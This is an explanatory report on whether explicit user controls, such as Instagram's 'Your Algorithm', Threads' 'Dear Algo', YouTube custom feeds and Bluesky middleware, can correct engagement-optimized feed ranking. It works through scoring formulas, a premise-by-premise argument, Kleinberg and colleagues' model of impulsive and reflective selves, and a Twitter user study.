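# Whether Explicit User Control Can Correct Engagement-Optimized Recommendation

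## How engagement ranking works and what controls users are offered

A recommender system is software that picks a few items from a very large collection for a particular person and puts them in order. On Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X, the resulting list, called the feed, fills the main screen. Most large platforms order the feed by predicted engagement, meaning behaviour the platform records, such as clicks, watch time, likes, comments and session length. What people click on is an imperfect guide to what they want. One proposed remedy is explicit control, meaning any way for users to deliberately tell a recommender what to show instead of leaving it to infer this from their behaviour. Several platforms moved towards this remedy in late 2025 and through 2026, once large language models (the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) could turn a typed sentence into an adjustment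 of the feed. Whether explicit control can work depends partly on how the feed is produced and which part of that process the control affects.

### From a pool of posts to an ordered feed

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, publishes short technical descriptions of its ranking systems. *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, updated in June 2026, describes a four-step process for suggesting posts from accounts a user may not follow. The system first gathers some of the public posts on Facebook, leaving out those that break the company's rules. It then collects signals, such as how many posts on a topic the user has liked in the past 30 days or which posts the user has shared in the past 180 days. Models use these signals to make predictions, and the system ranks the posts by those predictions.

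The predictions are about what a user will do. Meta's list includes how long the user will look at a post and whether they will like it, share it, send it privately to someone on another app, take a screenshot of it, join a group, or click the "X" that hides it. Each prediction is a number, usually a probability, produced by a model that engineers have fitted to a huge record of past cases. To predict a like, for example, the model estimates how often users with similar signals liked posts with similar features.

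A pile of separate predictions does not yet give an order. For that the system needs one number per item, and in Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, which covers short videos, the last step is indeed to calculate a "relevance score" for each video and sort by it. The usual way of getting from many predictions to one score is a weighted sum:

score(u, i) = w₁·p₁(u, i) + w₂·p₂(u, i) + … + wₙ·pₙ(u, i)

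Here u is the user, i is the item, pₖ(u, i) is the predicted probability that the user will perform action k on the item, and wₖ is the weight the platform's staff give that action. An unwelcome action, such as hiding a post, gets a negative weight. In its descriptions, Meta names the predictions but gives neither weights nor a formula, so this is the general form rather than Facebook's own. Working systems usually add steps after this, for instance to keep one account from filling the screen.

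Suppose a platform has three posts to rank for one user and uses five predictions. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Predicted action | Weight | Friend's holiday photo | Stranger's rant about parking | Guide to mending a puncture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Comment | 8 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Share | 10 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| View for over 30 seconds | 2 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
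| Hide the post | −20 | 0.005 | 0.03 | 0.005 |
| **Score** | | **0.82** | **1.54** | **1.20** |

The rant's score is 1 × 0.08 + 8 × 0.12 + 10 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.35 − 20 × 0.03 = 1.54, so it ranks first, followed by the puncture guide and then the photo. It ranks first even though this user is less likely to like it than either of the others and six times as likely to hide it. Most of its score comes from the chance that the user will comment, and the formula counts pleased and furious comments the same.

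The order also depends heavily on the weights, even when the user's tastes and the model's predictions stay the same. If the staff cut the weight on comments from 8 to 2, the puncture guide ranks first with 1.14, ahead of the rant at 0.82 and the photo at 0.58. If they leave comments at 8 and raise the weight on likes from 1 to 5, the friend's photo ranks first with 2.02.

### Why platforms rank by engagement, and what it stands in for

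Engagement data is plentiful because users leave a record for every post they scroll through, including the ones they pass without stopping. An engineer who changes a ranking weight can see the effect on watch time within days, but would have to wait a year to learn whether users are glad of the change by then. On a service funded by advertising, engagement is also closely tied to revenue, because users who stay longer see more advertisements. When YouTube tested a feed that viewers could define for themselves, it told creators that it was monitoring the effect on views, watch time and revenue.

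Instead of relying on engagement, a platform could survey users about what they value, but surveys take effort to answer and cover a tiny share of what users see. Meta wrote in *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023) that no single prediction perfectly measures how valuable a post is to someone, so it combines many predictions, a few of them based on survey answers.

That acknowledgement amounts to calling engagement a proxy, something measurable that a system optimizes in place of what matters but can't be measured directly. Meta says Facebook's suggested posts are meant to be content that people will find "relevant and valuable", but a few lines later it says its models select what people are "most likely to engage with". Many posts will fit both descriptions. The dispute over recommenders is about the posts that fit only one, and there is experimental evidence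 that such posts exist.

Engagement is a proxy for what people want, and what it misses depends on which of at least three kinds of preference is meant. Revealed preference, a term from economics, is what an observer infers a person wants from what the person does. Stated preference is what a person says they want when asked or when setting a control. Ideal preference is what a person says they would like to want or choose, as distinct from what they usually choose.

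Engagement ranking works from revealed preferences, which are inferred from what users do. Most explicit controls collect stated preferences, which are what users ask for, and hardly any ask about ideal preferences, which are what users would like to choose. For example, a nurse who comes off a late shift and watches forty minutes of strangers arguing reveals a preference for arguments. In the app's settings, she asks for more cookery and less politics. If a researcher asked what she would like to choose on such evenings, she might answer that she would like to be someone who puts the phone down and reads a novel. Reordering posts cannot satisfy that ideal preference, since the novel is not in the feed. People express both stated and ideal preferences in words, so the phrasing of a researcher's question determines which one an answer expresses.

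Meta calls likes, comments and reshares "explicit signals", and calls actions such as merely viewing a post "implicit" ones. This report counts both as engagement, because a person who likes a friend's photo is usually responding to the friend, not instructing a ranking system. Clicking "Show less" or "Show more" is an instruction, but Meta also treats "Show more" clicks as behaviour to predict. Its listed predictions include how likely a user is to click "Show more" if Facebook offers the option, estimated partly from the user's earlier clicks on that button.

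### What a control can act on

For years, users have had a few ways to indicate their preferences to recommenders. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, has nonetheless described the relation between users and recommenders as a one-sided conversation in which "you don't really get to tell it what you want" (Social Media Today, 2026). Existing controls differ considerably in what they affect, and they can be conveniently sorted using the scoring formula.

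The most familiar controls act on a single item. Meta's *User Control*, a list of the company's controls updated in March 2026, includes "Interested" and "Not interested" buttons and the "X" that removes a post from the Facebook feed. According to Meta's description of Facebook's suggested posts, "Show more" and "Show less" temporarily raise or lower the ranking scores of a post and similar posts. In the invented example, a "Show less" that halved the rant's score would reduce it to 0.77 and move the rant below the holiday photo. Muting or blocking an account has a similar effect on everything that account posts.

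Controls over topics reach further and are either hard or soft. A filter is a hard control because it removes matching posts from the pool before their scores matter. Meta's "Hidden Words" works this way, and the company's example is a vegetarian who hides suggested posts with "steak" in the caption. TikTok also has keyword filters. Newer versions use AI to catch synonyms and show the user which extra words they are filtering, according to Quick Online Tips' *How to Reset Your TikTok For You Page* (2026). A topic preference is a soft control because it shifts scores without guaranteeing that any post will appear or disappear. TikTok's "Manage topics" lets users turn more than ten broad categories up or down. Search Engine Land contrasts those generic categories, such as travel or current affairs, with Instagram's list, which reflects each person's recent activity.

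Plain-language requests let users ask for things that no menu of topics contains. YouTube's sample prompt asks for guided meditations under ten minutes, which combines a subject with a length. Business Standard describes a user who wants more smartphone reviews but fewer promotional videos, which a topic label such as "technology" would group together. Because a language model has to interpret the request and decide which posts fit it, users can be less certain of what the system will do than when they choose from a menu.

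A control over the ranking objective would let users change the weights. The user in the example could make comments count for less on every topic, and the puncture guide would then rank above the rant. A platform might offer this as a slider between posts that hold attention and posts that people later rate as worth their time. Meta's list includes no such control, and YouTube's prompt-built feeds and X's topic timelines don't provide one either. Those tools let users say what a feed should be about, but the company still decides what counts as a good post within it.

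Another approach is to replace the ranking altogether. Bluesky, a social network that began in 2019 as a side project at Twitter, lets people choose among many feeds, each with its own algorithm. Leech's *How to train your algorithm* describes this as reversing the usual default, the setting that applies when the user does nothing. Outside developers and ordinary users write many of Bluesky's custom feeds, so these feeds are a working example of middleware, independent software that ranks or filters a platform's content for users. Threads also has what it calls custom feeds, which users assemble from chosen topics or people, but Meta's software supplies them.

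Other controls limit or reset profiling, the use of a person's recorded behaviour to rank content for them. A non-profiled feed does not use the person's history; it may, for example, show posts from followed accounts in chronological order. Meta's apps offer such a feed, and European Union law requires large platforms to provide one. TikTok's "Refresh your For You feed" is a milder control that restarts recommendations as though the person had just joined, without changing their settings or followed accounts. Their new behaviour immediately begins to build a new profile.

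Finally, some controls are meant to manage the time people spend on a platform without changing the ranking. Meta offers a daily limit, which reminds users to stop but doesn't lock them out, and a sleep mode that silences notifications at set hours. These controls come closest to serving ideal preferences like the nurse's.

### The tools launched since late 2025

Nearly all the new products are topic controls, plain-language requests, or a mixture of the two.

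| Tool | Launch | What the user does | How long a request lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram "Your Algorithm" | Test in October 2025; Reels in the US, 10 December 2025; Explore, 15 April 2026; main feed, 10 June 2026 | Edits a list of topics | No expiry announced |
| Threads "Dear Algo" | February 2026 | Writes a public post | Three days |
| X "Custom Timelines" | April 2026 | Pins a topic from a menu | No expiry announced |
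| Threads "Your Algo" | 16 June 2026 | Makes a private request | One, three or seven days |
| Facebook "Your algorithm" | 13 October 2026 | Adds topics and types comments on posts | No expiry announced |
| YouTube custom feeds | Single-feed test by May 2026; wider US release, 22 October 2026 | Types a prompt that becomes a separate feed | Until 30 days pass without use |

Instagram's tool is the most developed of Meta's three. *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025), which Instagram has extended with each release, confirms the dates from December onwards; Social Media Today is the source for the earlier limited test. Users open an AI-written summary of the topics that shape their recommendations, mark what they want more or less of, and can type in new topics. Since June 2026, a single list of topics has governed Reels (short videos), Explore (the discovery page)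 and the main feed wherever the app runs in English. Posts that appear because of a listed interest can carry a label such as "From Running", so users can see some of the effect.

Threads users began addressing the algorithm in their posts as a joke, and in December 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced a test of "Dear Algo", a feature that would act on these requests. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) introduced it in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand. The request has to be a public post, and anyone who reposts it applies the same preference to their own feed. Having to post publicly is awkward, especially for someone who wants to see less about, say, an illness. "Your Algo" lets users make requests privately. CNA's *Meta's Threads reaches 500 million monthly users, rolls out new features* (2026) dates this version to 16 June and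 adds Canada to the list of countries. Exame's *Meta reforça comunidades após Threads alcançar 500 milhões de usuários* (2026) reports that users can choose to apply a request for one, three or seven days, so someone with a lasting preference, such as never wanting to read about diets, must keep renewing it.

Facebook's version followed in the autumn (ETV Bharat, *'Your Algorithm'*, 2026). It has a list of topics, and when users click "Interested" or "Not interested", it also shows follow-up questions that they can answer in their own words. Meta promises in *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026) that recommendations will respond within the same session.

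YouTube instead gives each prompt its own feed at the top of the Home page and leaves the standard feed in place. Rijo (2026), in *YouTube lifts custom feed limit to 3, or 8 for Premium members*, reported that the October release lets non-paying viewers keep three custom feeds and Premium subscribers eight. The release covers signed-in viewers aged 13 or over who use the site in English in the United States. X also ties control to payment. According to MacRumors' *X Rolls Out AI-Powered Custom Timelines for Premium Users* (2026), X's custom timelines cover more than 75 topics and launched for Premium subscribers on iPhones and iPads, alongside a tool for snoozing topics such as politics or sport in the main feed.

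None of these tools replaces inference from behaviour, and most depend on it. Instagram's list starts from what the system has already inferred. Facebook combines the typed text with everything its models have gathered from likes, comments and viewing. Kumari explains in *X introduces Grok AI-powered 'Custom Timelines' for personalised feeds* that Grok, X's chatbot, sorts posts by topic while the ordinary recommender tailors them to past activity, and that the company expects better results on topics a person already engages with. The tool may therefore be less useful for developing a new interest. The dependence is clearest on YouTube, where pausing watch history, itself an explicit control that limits profiling, removes access to custom feeds.

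How people use these controls can also affect their main recommendations. Videos that someone watches in a YouTube custom feed join their watch history and may change what the main feed recommends. On Threads, requested posts are labelled with the reason they appear. Connor Hayes, who runs the app, told users that engaging with many of these posts should lead the main algorithm to keep showing similar ones, according to Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'*. A request can therefore have an effect beyond its three days if the user clicks on the posts, but it will lapse if they scroll past them, even if they made the request sincerely.

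## The argument for user control, premise by premise

Advocates of explicit control often argue that people are unhappy with what engagement ranking shows them, so platforms should let them say what they want instead. Written out in full, this argument has seven premises, and a person can accept some of them while doubting others.

1. Engagement diverges from what users want, often enough to matter.
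2. Where the two diverge, what users say they want is a better guide than what they do.
3. Users can say what they want precisely enough for a recommender to act on it.
4. Given the choice, users will choose what they want and keep to it.
5. The system will obey.
6. For ordinary users, and not only enthusiasts, the result is worth the effort.
7. What is good for each person who chooses is good enough overall.

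If all seven hold, explicit control corrects engagement-optimized recommendation.

The nurse who watches strangers argue after a late shift but asks the app for less politics illustrates each premise. Premise 1 is true of her if she did not want to watch the arguments, and premise 2 is true if her request is closer to what she wants. Her request must also tell the system enough, and "less politics" may or may not cover an argument about parking. She must leave the setting alone on the next bad evening. The software must show her fewer arguments, and the change must be worth the time she spends in the settings. Finally, her seeing less politics must not harm other people too much, since she votes in the same elections as they do.

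The first six premises show only that control improves the feed for people who use it, and premise 7 extends that conclusion to everyone else. Premises 3 and 6 are in tension, because a more exact request usually takes more effort to write. Someone can accept premise 1 without supporting user control, since a company could also respond to bad proxies by surveying users and changing the weights itself.

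### Three versions of the argument

Advocates of user control expect it to work in different ways. Some expect it to improve the feed of the person who sets the control. Others see users' choices as training data from which a company can learn what people value and improve the ranking for everybody. Advocates of middleware want independent organisations to supply competing rankers for users to choose from. These versions of the argument rely on its premises to different degrees.

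| Premise | Remedy for the user | Training data | Competition between rankers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Engagement diverges from wants | Needed | Needed | Not needed if the aim is to disperse power |
| 2. Stated wants are a better guide | Needed | Needed | Needed for the choice of ranker |
| 3. Users can be precise enough | Needed from each user | Needed from a sample | Users need only pick a provider |
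| 4. Users choose what they want and keep to it | Needed | Not needed | Needed from enough users to sustain rival rankers |
| 5. The system obeys | Needed | Company must give the answers real weight | Platform must let outside rankers work |
| 6. The effort is worth it | Needed | Needed only for the sample | Needed, but delegation reduces the effort |
| 7. Good for each is good enough overall | Needed | Needed | Needed, unless dispersing power is itself the aim |

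The difference between user control as a remedy and as a source of training data matters most when few people use the controls. Suppose 1% of a platform's ten million users do. Controls that change only the user's own feed would help at most 100,000 people, but if the platform also trains its recommender on their requests, those requests could alter the feed for all ten million.

### A remedy for the person who uses it

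*Behaviorism is Not Enough* (Ekstrand and Willemsen, 2016) objects to the habit among recommender-system researchers of ignoring what users say whenever it conflicts with what they do. It cites a conference talk in which Neil Hunt discussed Netflix's key metric, whether users watch films. That metric cannot distinguish someone who gets value from the service from someone who is addicted to it.

Ekstrand and Willemsen offer two possible explanations for why people say one thing and do another. People may not understand their own desires, in which case a system that ignores their words and follows their behaviour will recommend well. Or they may be dissatisfied with their behaviour and want to change it, in which case that system will entrench the habit. Premise 2 holds only in the second case, and a log of clicks looks the same in both. Ekstrand and Willemsen accept that behavioural data works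 better in many current applications, but they argue that some goals need more than a record of past behaviour, such as eating healthier food, changing one's taste in music, or escaping a feed full of "hate-reads".

The proposed remedy is more ambitious than a list of topics. One example is an energy-saving recommender that orders measures by difficulty and suggests those within a person's reach, so that switching off the lights comes before buying an efficient washing machine. Such a system needs information about what the person is trying to achieve, which Instagram's list of subjects they want to see doesn't provide.

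Adam Mosseri makes a different case for that list in an essay he posted on Threads in June 2026, the week the tool reached Instagram's main feed. By his account, TikTok built its feed around accounts that users had never chosen to follow, YouTube switched to this model in 2016, and X and Threads switched in 2023. Instagram began a gradual move in 2020, as people took their personal posts to stories and private messages and recommendations filled the gap. Following an account had been a meaningful way to shape one's feed, but as recommendations took over, he writes, "that tool quietly stopped working". Mosseri thinks language models offer a replacement. Ranking systems represent posts as coordinates, with similar posts close together, and a language model can now describe a cluster of them in words that users can read and correct.

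None of this relies on premise 1. Mosseri writes that the recommendations "themselves aren't the issue". His evidence that people value them is a measure of engagement, the billions of times a day that Instagram users share them in private messages. He is troubled that people feel the experience is "happening to them rather than being shaped by them". If the problem is a feeling, a cosmetic control might relieve it, because such a control can please users while changing little of what they see.

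Meta also has money at stake, and Mosseri says giving people this power is "in our best interest as a business". The tool doesn't restore the kind of control he says people have lost. In Engadget's *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*, the reporter asked it for "posts from people I follow" and got no results, although the app has a separate feed for followed accounts. In an earlier question-and-answer session reported by Social Media Today, Mosseri said Instagram had tested a following-only feed several times. He said some users were happy with it and others forgot they were in it, but overall people used Instagram "less and less over time".

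Instagram's head repeated the point in September 2026, while Australia was consulting on a law that would make platforms prompt users to turn ranking off. He told journalists that a chronological feed fills up with posts from companies and publishers, that engagement can fall by as much as 50%, and that satisfaction drops sharply (Constantin, 2026, *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*). Constantin replies that the bill's supporters regard time on the platform as the harm, so they want engagement to fall. A real fall in satisfaction would be a better objection, but the measurements come from the company that would lose revenue.

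Social Media Today suspects that Meta is counting on people not bothering to edit their topics. Mosseri's plans from late June 2026 are some evidence against this. The Next Web (2026) reported that he wanted the tool to become "central" to Instagram, and that the prototypes included a pull-down menu in the main feed and buttons under each Reel. If Meta hoped few people would use the tool, it would have little reason to make it more prominent. Meta may instead welcome any control that doesn't reduce the time people spend in the app.

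### Better training data for everyone

Using control as training data fits easily into the scoring formula. A company can add a weighted term for the probability that a user would say a post was worth seeing. Its engineers train the model on cases where people did say so, then apply it to everyone, including people who have never opened the settings. Ekstrand and Willemsen suggest that if a site lets people choose among several algorithms, it can also learn from their choices which algorithm suits which person and purpose.

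WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* describes a related experiment that its writers worked on with Meta employees. They changed Facebook's ranking for volunteers so that it responded to their feedback over several months, aiming to optimize for some measure of long-term value instead of engagement. Such an experiment can show that a platform is able to act on users' feedback, but whether that feedback also improves the feed for people who give none is a separate question.

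That depends on a premise missing from the list of seven: users who give feedback must resemble those who don't. If most users of a "less politics" button are tired of politics, a model fitted to their clicks could wrongly hide political posts from people who enjoy them. The company can correct for this by surveying a random sample, but then it learns what users want mainly from the survey. Users also get little control in the ordinary sense, because the company still decides how much weight to give their answers.

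### Competition between rankers

The middleware proposal began as a response to the political power of big platforms. In January 2020 a Stanford University programme convened the group behind the *Report of the Working Group on Platform Scale*, led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama. The group proposed an "editorial layer" between the platforms and their users. Outside companies would label, filter or reorder a platform's posts, and each user would choose one of these companies. Fukuyama argued in Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) that large private companies have "neither the capacity nor the legitimacy" to decide which information to amplify or suppress. His example of existing middleware was NewsGuard, a browser add-on that rated the credibility of more than 6,000 news and information sources.

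Delegation reduces the demands on users. In *Shaping the Future of Social Media with Middleware*, Hogg, DiResta and colleagues (2024) imagine people subscribing to feeds from the *New York Times*, Fox News or their local church. Subscribers would only need to know whom to trust, without having to describe their ideal feed or understand the ranking.

Fukuyama prefers this to the alternatives. In *Making the Internet Safe for Democracy* (2021), he finds antitrust action, content regulation, data portability and privacy law each inadequate. He gives some of his reasons in a reply to critics, *The Future of Platform Power* (2021). Antitrust cases move slowly, and a broken-up Facebook might grow dominant again because people join the network that others already use. Americans are too divided to agree on rules about content. Privacy law could entrench companies that already hold huge amounts of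 data.

This reasoning would hold even if premise 1 were false. If engagement ranking gave every user exactly what they wanted, one company would still decide which political posts millions of people see. Conversely, middleware could succeed by Fukuyama's standard without correcting the recommender, if people chose rankers that were even better at holding their attention. His critics expect middleware to leave toxic content untouched or make it worse. He answers that public policy in a country with free speech cannot aim to eliminate such content, and that the goal is to stop a few platforms from amplifying it or silencing political voices. Hogg and colleagues tie middleware more closely to engagement, arguing that a choice of feeds would weaken the incentive to produce clickbait and ragebait, but they also warn of polarization, harassment and echo chambers.

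Daphne Keller, a legal scholar and former Google lawyer, supports the idea but identifies four unsolved problems in her contribution to *The Future of Platform Power* (2021). Small firms may be unable to process a platform's data, nobody has settled how they would earn money, and judging so much content is expensive. The fourth problem is other people's privacy. If a middleware provider cannot see posts that a user's friends share privately, it may miss content from over 80% of Facebook users, by her rough estimate. If it can see them, the friends no longer control who handles their data. Keller also recalls the Internet Content Rating Association, which hoped in the early 2000s that churches, charities and other groups would publish lists of sites to block or allow. The groups never took part, partly because the work was hard and unpaid.

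Fukuyama proposed making platforms share advertising revenue with middleware firms. He also came to think that only a lighter form of middleware was politically feasible, in which outside services label the content that platforms serve. This would avoid some of the difficulties Keller identified, but platforms would still rank content by engagement.

Bluesky offers a more favorable test because its network is designed to be open to outside developers. In *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026) collected data on 88,302 custom feeds and interviewed 24 people who run them. They used likes as a proxy for subscribers, since Bluesky does not reveal who has pinned or viewed a feed. About 39,000 feeds had no likes. The rest had a median of three, and only 121 had more than 1,000, on a network with over 45 million accounts.

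The feed creators are unpaid hobbyists who lack the detailed interaction data that Bluesky holds. Of the 24 interviewed, 23 used keyword matching for at least part of their selection, and only one had built a personalized algorithm. So far, openness has led to many topic filters but few rivals to a large platform's recommender. This only weakly supports the competitive form of premise 4, though a few widely used feeds could still matter to the people who rely on them.

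The forum post *How to solve the argument about what the algorithm should do* goes further than the lighter form of Fukuyama's proposal. It would let anyone write and upload a ranking algorithm, or pick someone else's from something like an app store. The law would require large platforms to offer this and to make a plain chronological feed the default. Much of the effect might come from the default, which changes the feed even for people who choose nothing. Commenters asked how an outsider could build a good ranker without the platform's data, and predicted that political factions would build extreme ones. The author, who admitted to limited technical knowledge, suggested that platforms could provide a restricted connection to their data or send the data to the user's device.

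### Control as something people are owed

The same forum author acknowledged the objection that people might well choose amusing algorithms over "healthy" ones, but argued that they should have the choice anyway. On this view, people are owed control as a matter of autonomy, whether or not it makes them better off. Adults choose their own books and friends without first having to prove that their choices make them happier.

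Ekstrand and Willemsen develop this idea more fully, adding to their practical case a philosophical argument that user participation is "intrinsically good". They borrow the notion of reciprocity, the give-and-take of two people talking face to face, from Ursula Franklin, a writer on technology. Without reciprocity, users can only accept or reject what the system gives them. Ekstrand and Willemsen also argue that every ranking metric reflects somebody's values because it contains a judgement about what makes a good recommendation, and that users have a claim to be heard about whose values it reflects. Mosseri appeals to a similar principle when he writes that people should have "a meaningful amount of agency" over products that take up so much of their time.

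The case is stronger for a feed than for most products, because the platform ranks posts using a record of the user's own behaviour, and leaving may mean losing touch with friends who stay. A sceptic can answer that newspaper editors choose the front page without instructions from readers, and no one thinks this violates readers' autonomy. But an editor prints the same front page for everyone rather than adjusting it to each reader's weaknesses. Readers can also turn to any other page, while a feed's users never see most of the posts that the ranking passed over.

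An argument from autonomy doesn't need most of the seven premises. It doesn't matter whether engagement misreports people's wants, whether they choose well, or whether many of them use the controls, since a person can hold a right without exercising it. Premise 7 still limits the argument, because a claim to run one's own life rarely extends to harming others. Premise 5 becomes stricter. A cosmetic control might pass as a remedy if it made users more satisfied, but it would still wrong them if they are owed a real say. Topic menus may also fail to give users a real say, because they leave the ranking objective to the company.

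Advocates of consumer sovereignty and paternalism have long disagreed about how far people's own choices should outrank other judgements of their good. Even if people's own choices always take priority, it follows only that platforms have a duty to offer control, not that control corrects the recommender. A platform could fully meet that duty and still rank almost every feed by engagement if nearly everyone kept the default.

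## When engagement misreports what people want

Premise 1 of the argument for control is that engagement diverges from what users want often enough to matter. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue that this divergence has a more basic cause than advertising, which critics often blame. They model a platform whose only aim is to make its users happy, and show that it can still leave them worse off because it infers what they want from what they do. They compare it to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may love crisps, or may be hoping that the host will take the bowl away.

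### A user with two selves

In the model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as what the user really wants, although philosophers dispute whether that self has the better claim. The user goes through a stream of items, such as posts or videos, and four numbers determine how the session turns out:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
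- W is the outside value, meaning what the user would gain by spending the same time elsewhere.
- q is the span, the probability after each item that the reflective self wants another.
- p is the moreishness, the probability that an item makes the user go on to the next one without deciding to.

The user's impulsive self reacts to each item first. If the item appeals to it, the user goes straight to the next one. If not, the reflective self decides whether to continue, and the user leaves once that self has had enough.

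On average, the reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) items. Each gives the user v but takes up time worth W, for a net gain of v − W. The session may then overrun, because the user can leave only when an item fails to trigger the impulsive self. The overrun averages p/(1 − p) items, which are worth nothing to the reflective self and still cost W each. Adding the two parts together gives:

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

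expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and it takes the overrun into account. If the expected utility is negative, the user stays away and both numbers are zero.

When v = 2, W = 1, and q and p are both 0.8, the reflective self wants five items, for a net gain of 5, but the user sees four more, for a net loss of 4. The session lasts nine items and leaves the user better off by 1. If q is instead 8/9 and p is 0, with v and W unchanged, the user sees the nine items the reflective self wants and then stops, better off by 9. A platform that records only session length would record nine items in both cases.

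### Why maximizing engagement can leave users with nothing

If p is zero and all items are equally valuable, longer sessions mean happier users, so engagement seems a sensible guide. It becomes less reliable when a platform can lengthen sessions by choosing more moreish content. This table keeps v at 2, W at 1 and q at 0.8.

| Moreishness (p) | Session length | User's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
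| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| Above 5/6 | 0 | 0 (the user stays away) |

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only the moreishness of content varies, sessions are longest at the point where a visit is worth nothing to the user. As long as a visit has some value, slightly more moreish content makes it longer, so a platform that maximizes session length has a reason to keep making content more moreish until that value is gone. Its engineers would see engagement rise with every change and then collapse when the user quit. The model offers an explanation for why some heavy users suddenly announce that they are deleting their accounts.

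Moreish content can be good for users, since gripping posts are often better. Suppose that value v rises with moreishness p, so that v = 2 + p. The user's utility then peaks at 6.5, when p is about 0.55, compared with 5 from a feed with no moreishness. Maximizing engagement still raises p too far, to about 0.9, where utility falls to zero.

Engagement can also mislead when users never act on impulse. A cook who needs one short video on boning a chicken may have to sit through a long series to learn the same thing. With p at zero, five items worth 3 each give a utility of 10, while twenty items worth 1.2 each give a utility of 4 and a session four times as long. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging feed is worse for the user than another available feed, it must either be more moreish than the user's best feed or combine a longer span with less valuable items.

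Engagement is therefore a good proxy when no content is very moreish and all content is about equally valuable. For example, if p never exceeds 0.1, every v is within 0.05 of 2 and the user's best session lasts nine items, maximizing engagement reduces the user's utility by at most about 1.1 out of roughly 9. A platform for lecture recordings might come close to those conditions, but one that mixes lectures with celebrity gossip probably wouldn't.

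A platform can't determine from session lengths alone which kind of content it has. The same applies to middleware. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a browser plug-in designed to re-rank posts for the user's benefit would also have to favour engaging posts if its only data were the user's past behaviour.

They suggest that a platform ask a sample of users how long they had meant to stay. In the nine-item session with p at 0.8, the true answer is five items, and the four extra items indicate moreishness. The platform could also test whether people rate long sessions lower than short ones, or insert a break and see how many leave. If more users chose to add break reminders while engagement was rising, that would suggest the rise was bad for them. An explicit control can therefore be informative even if it does little for the person who uses it.

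### Adding a control to the model

The figures in this table are this report's own calculations from Kleinberg and colleagues' two equations. Kleinberg and colleagues do not calculate the effect of a topic list or a typed request. W is 1 and q is 0.8 throughout.

| Situation | v | p | Session length | User's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 2 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Control makes the feed less moreish | 2 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
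| Control makes items more valuable | 3 | 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| Platform re-optimizes engagement after value rises | 3 | 10/11 | 15 | 0 |

A nurse who watches political arguments after a late shift might ask for less politics or more cookery. Either request would make her better off, but asking for less politics would shorten her session by a third, while asking for more cookery would leave it unchanged. A company that judges its tools by watch time therefore has more reason to let her ask for more cookery than for less politics.

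The last row shows that her gain disappears if the company keeps tuning everything else for session length. Better items make her willing to put up with a longer overrun, so p can rise to 10/11 before she stops visiting. If v had stayed at 2, the same tuning could have stretched the session to only ten items. The platform still follows her request for cookery videos, but it picks the ones that are hardest to stop watching.

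A control that capped moreishness at 0.5 would block that route, but the company could still pad the feed. If it started from the second row of the table and raised q to 0.9 while v fell to 1.2, the session would lengthen from 6 items to 11 and utility would fall from 4 to 1. A control would fully protect the user only if it changed what the company optimizes, and none of the topic tools launched since late 2025 does that.

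Offering users more items to choose from doesn't necessarily help either. Kleinberg and colleagues extend their model to pages that show several possible next items, as YouTube does when autoplay is off. More options give the reflective self a better choice, but each preview is another chance to trigger the impulsive self. If each has a 20% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of six will is about 74%. In their simulations, the number of options that maximizes engagement tends to be higher than the number best for the user, although they also construct a case where it is lower.

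All these results depend on simplifying assumptions, and the re-optimization result depends on the most. It assumes that the company can make content more moreish without making it less valuable, and that the company cares about the length of each session rather than total use. The second assumption matters a great deal if people's alternatives vary from one evening to the next. Suppose that W is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.5 and 2, with v at 2 and q at 0.8. When p is 0.8, the user opens the app on 41% of evenings and sees nine items each time, an average of 3.7 an evening. When p is 0.5, the user opens it on 78% of evenings and sees six, an average of 4.7. A company that measured total use would then gain by making its feed less moreish. That wouldn't hold for users who rarely have anything better to do, since they would open the app anyway.

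Other assumptions make the model too optimistic. It assumes that the reflective self always foresees the overrun and never makes a visit it expects to regret. People who underestimate how long they will scroll would keep coming back even when their visits leave them worse off, so the worst outcome could fall below zero. The model also leaves out habits, which could make a feed harder to resist the more someone uses it. But it may exaggerate the harm by treating everything in the overrun as worthless, when the sixth video might be fairly good even for someone who wanted only five. Real companies, including Meta, also don't rely on session length alone.

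### What users said about their Twitter feeds

The model shows how engagement could misreport what people want, but not how often it does. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied this question on Twitter (now X) in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 adults in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension hid the tweets while it recorded the first ten that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed.

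Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. They judged what emotions each tweet's author expressed, how the tweet made them feel and whether it was political. They also said whether they wanted to see tweets like it when they used Twitter, which was the measure of stated preference. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. The pattern was similar when they had GPT-4, a language model, label the tweets' content instead.

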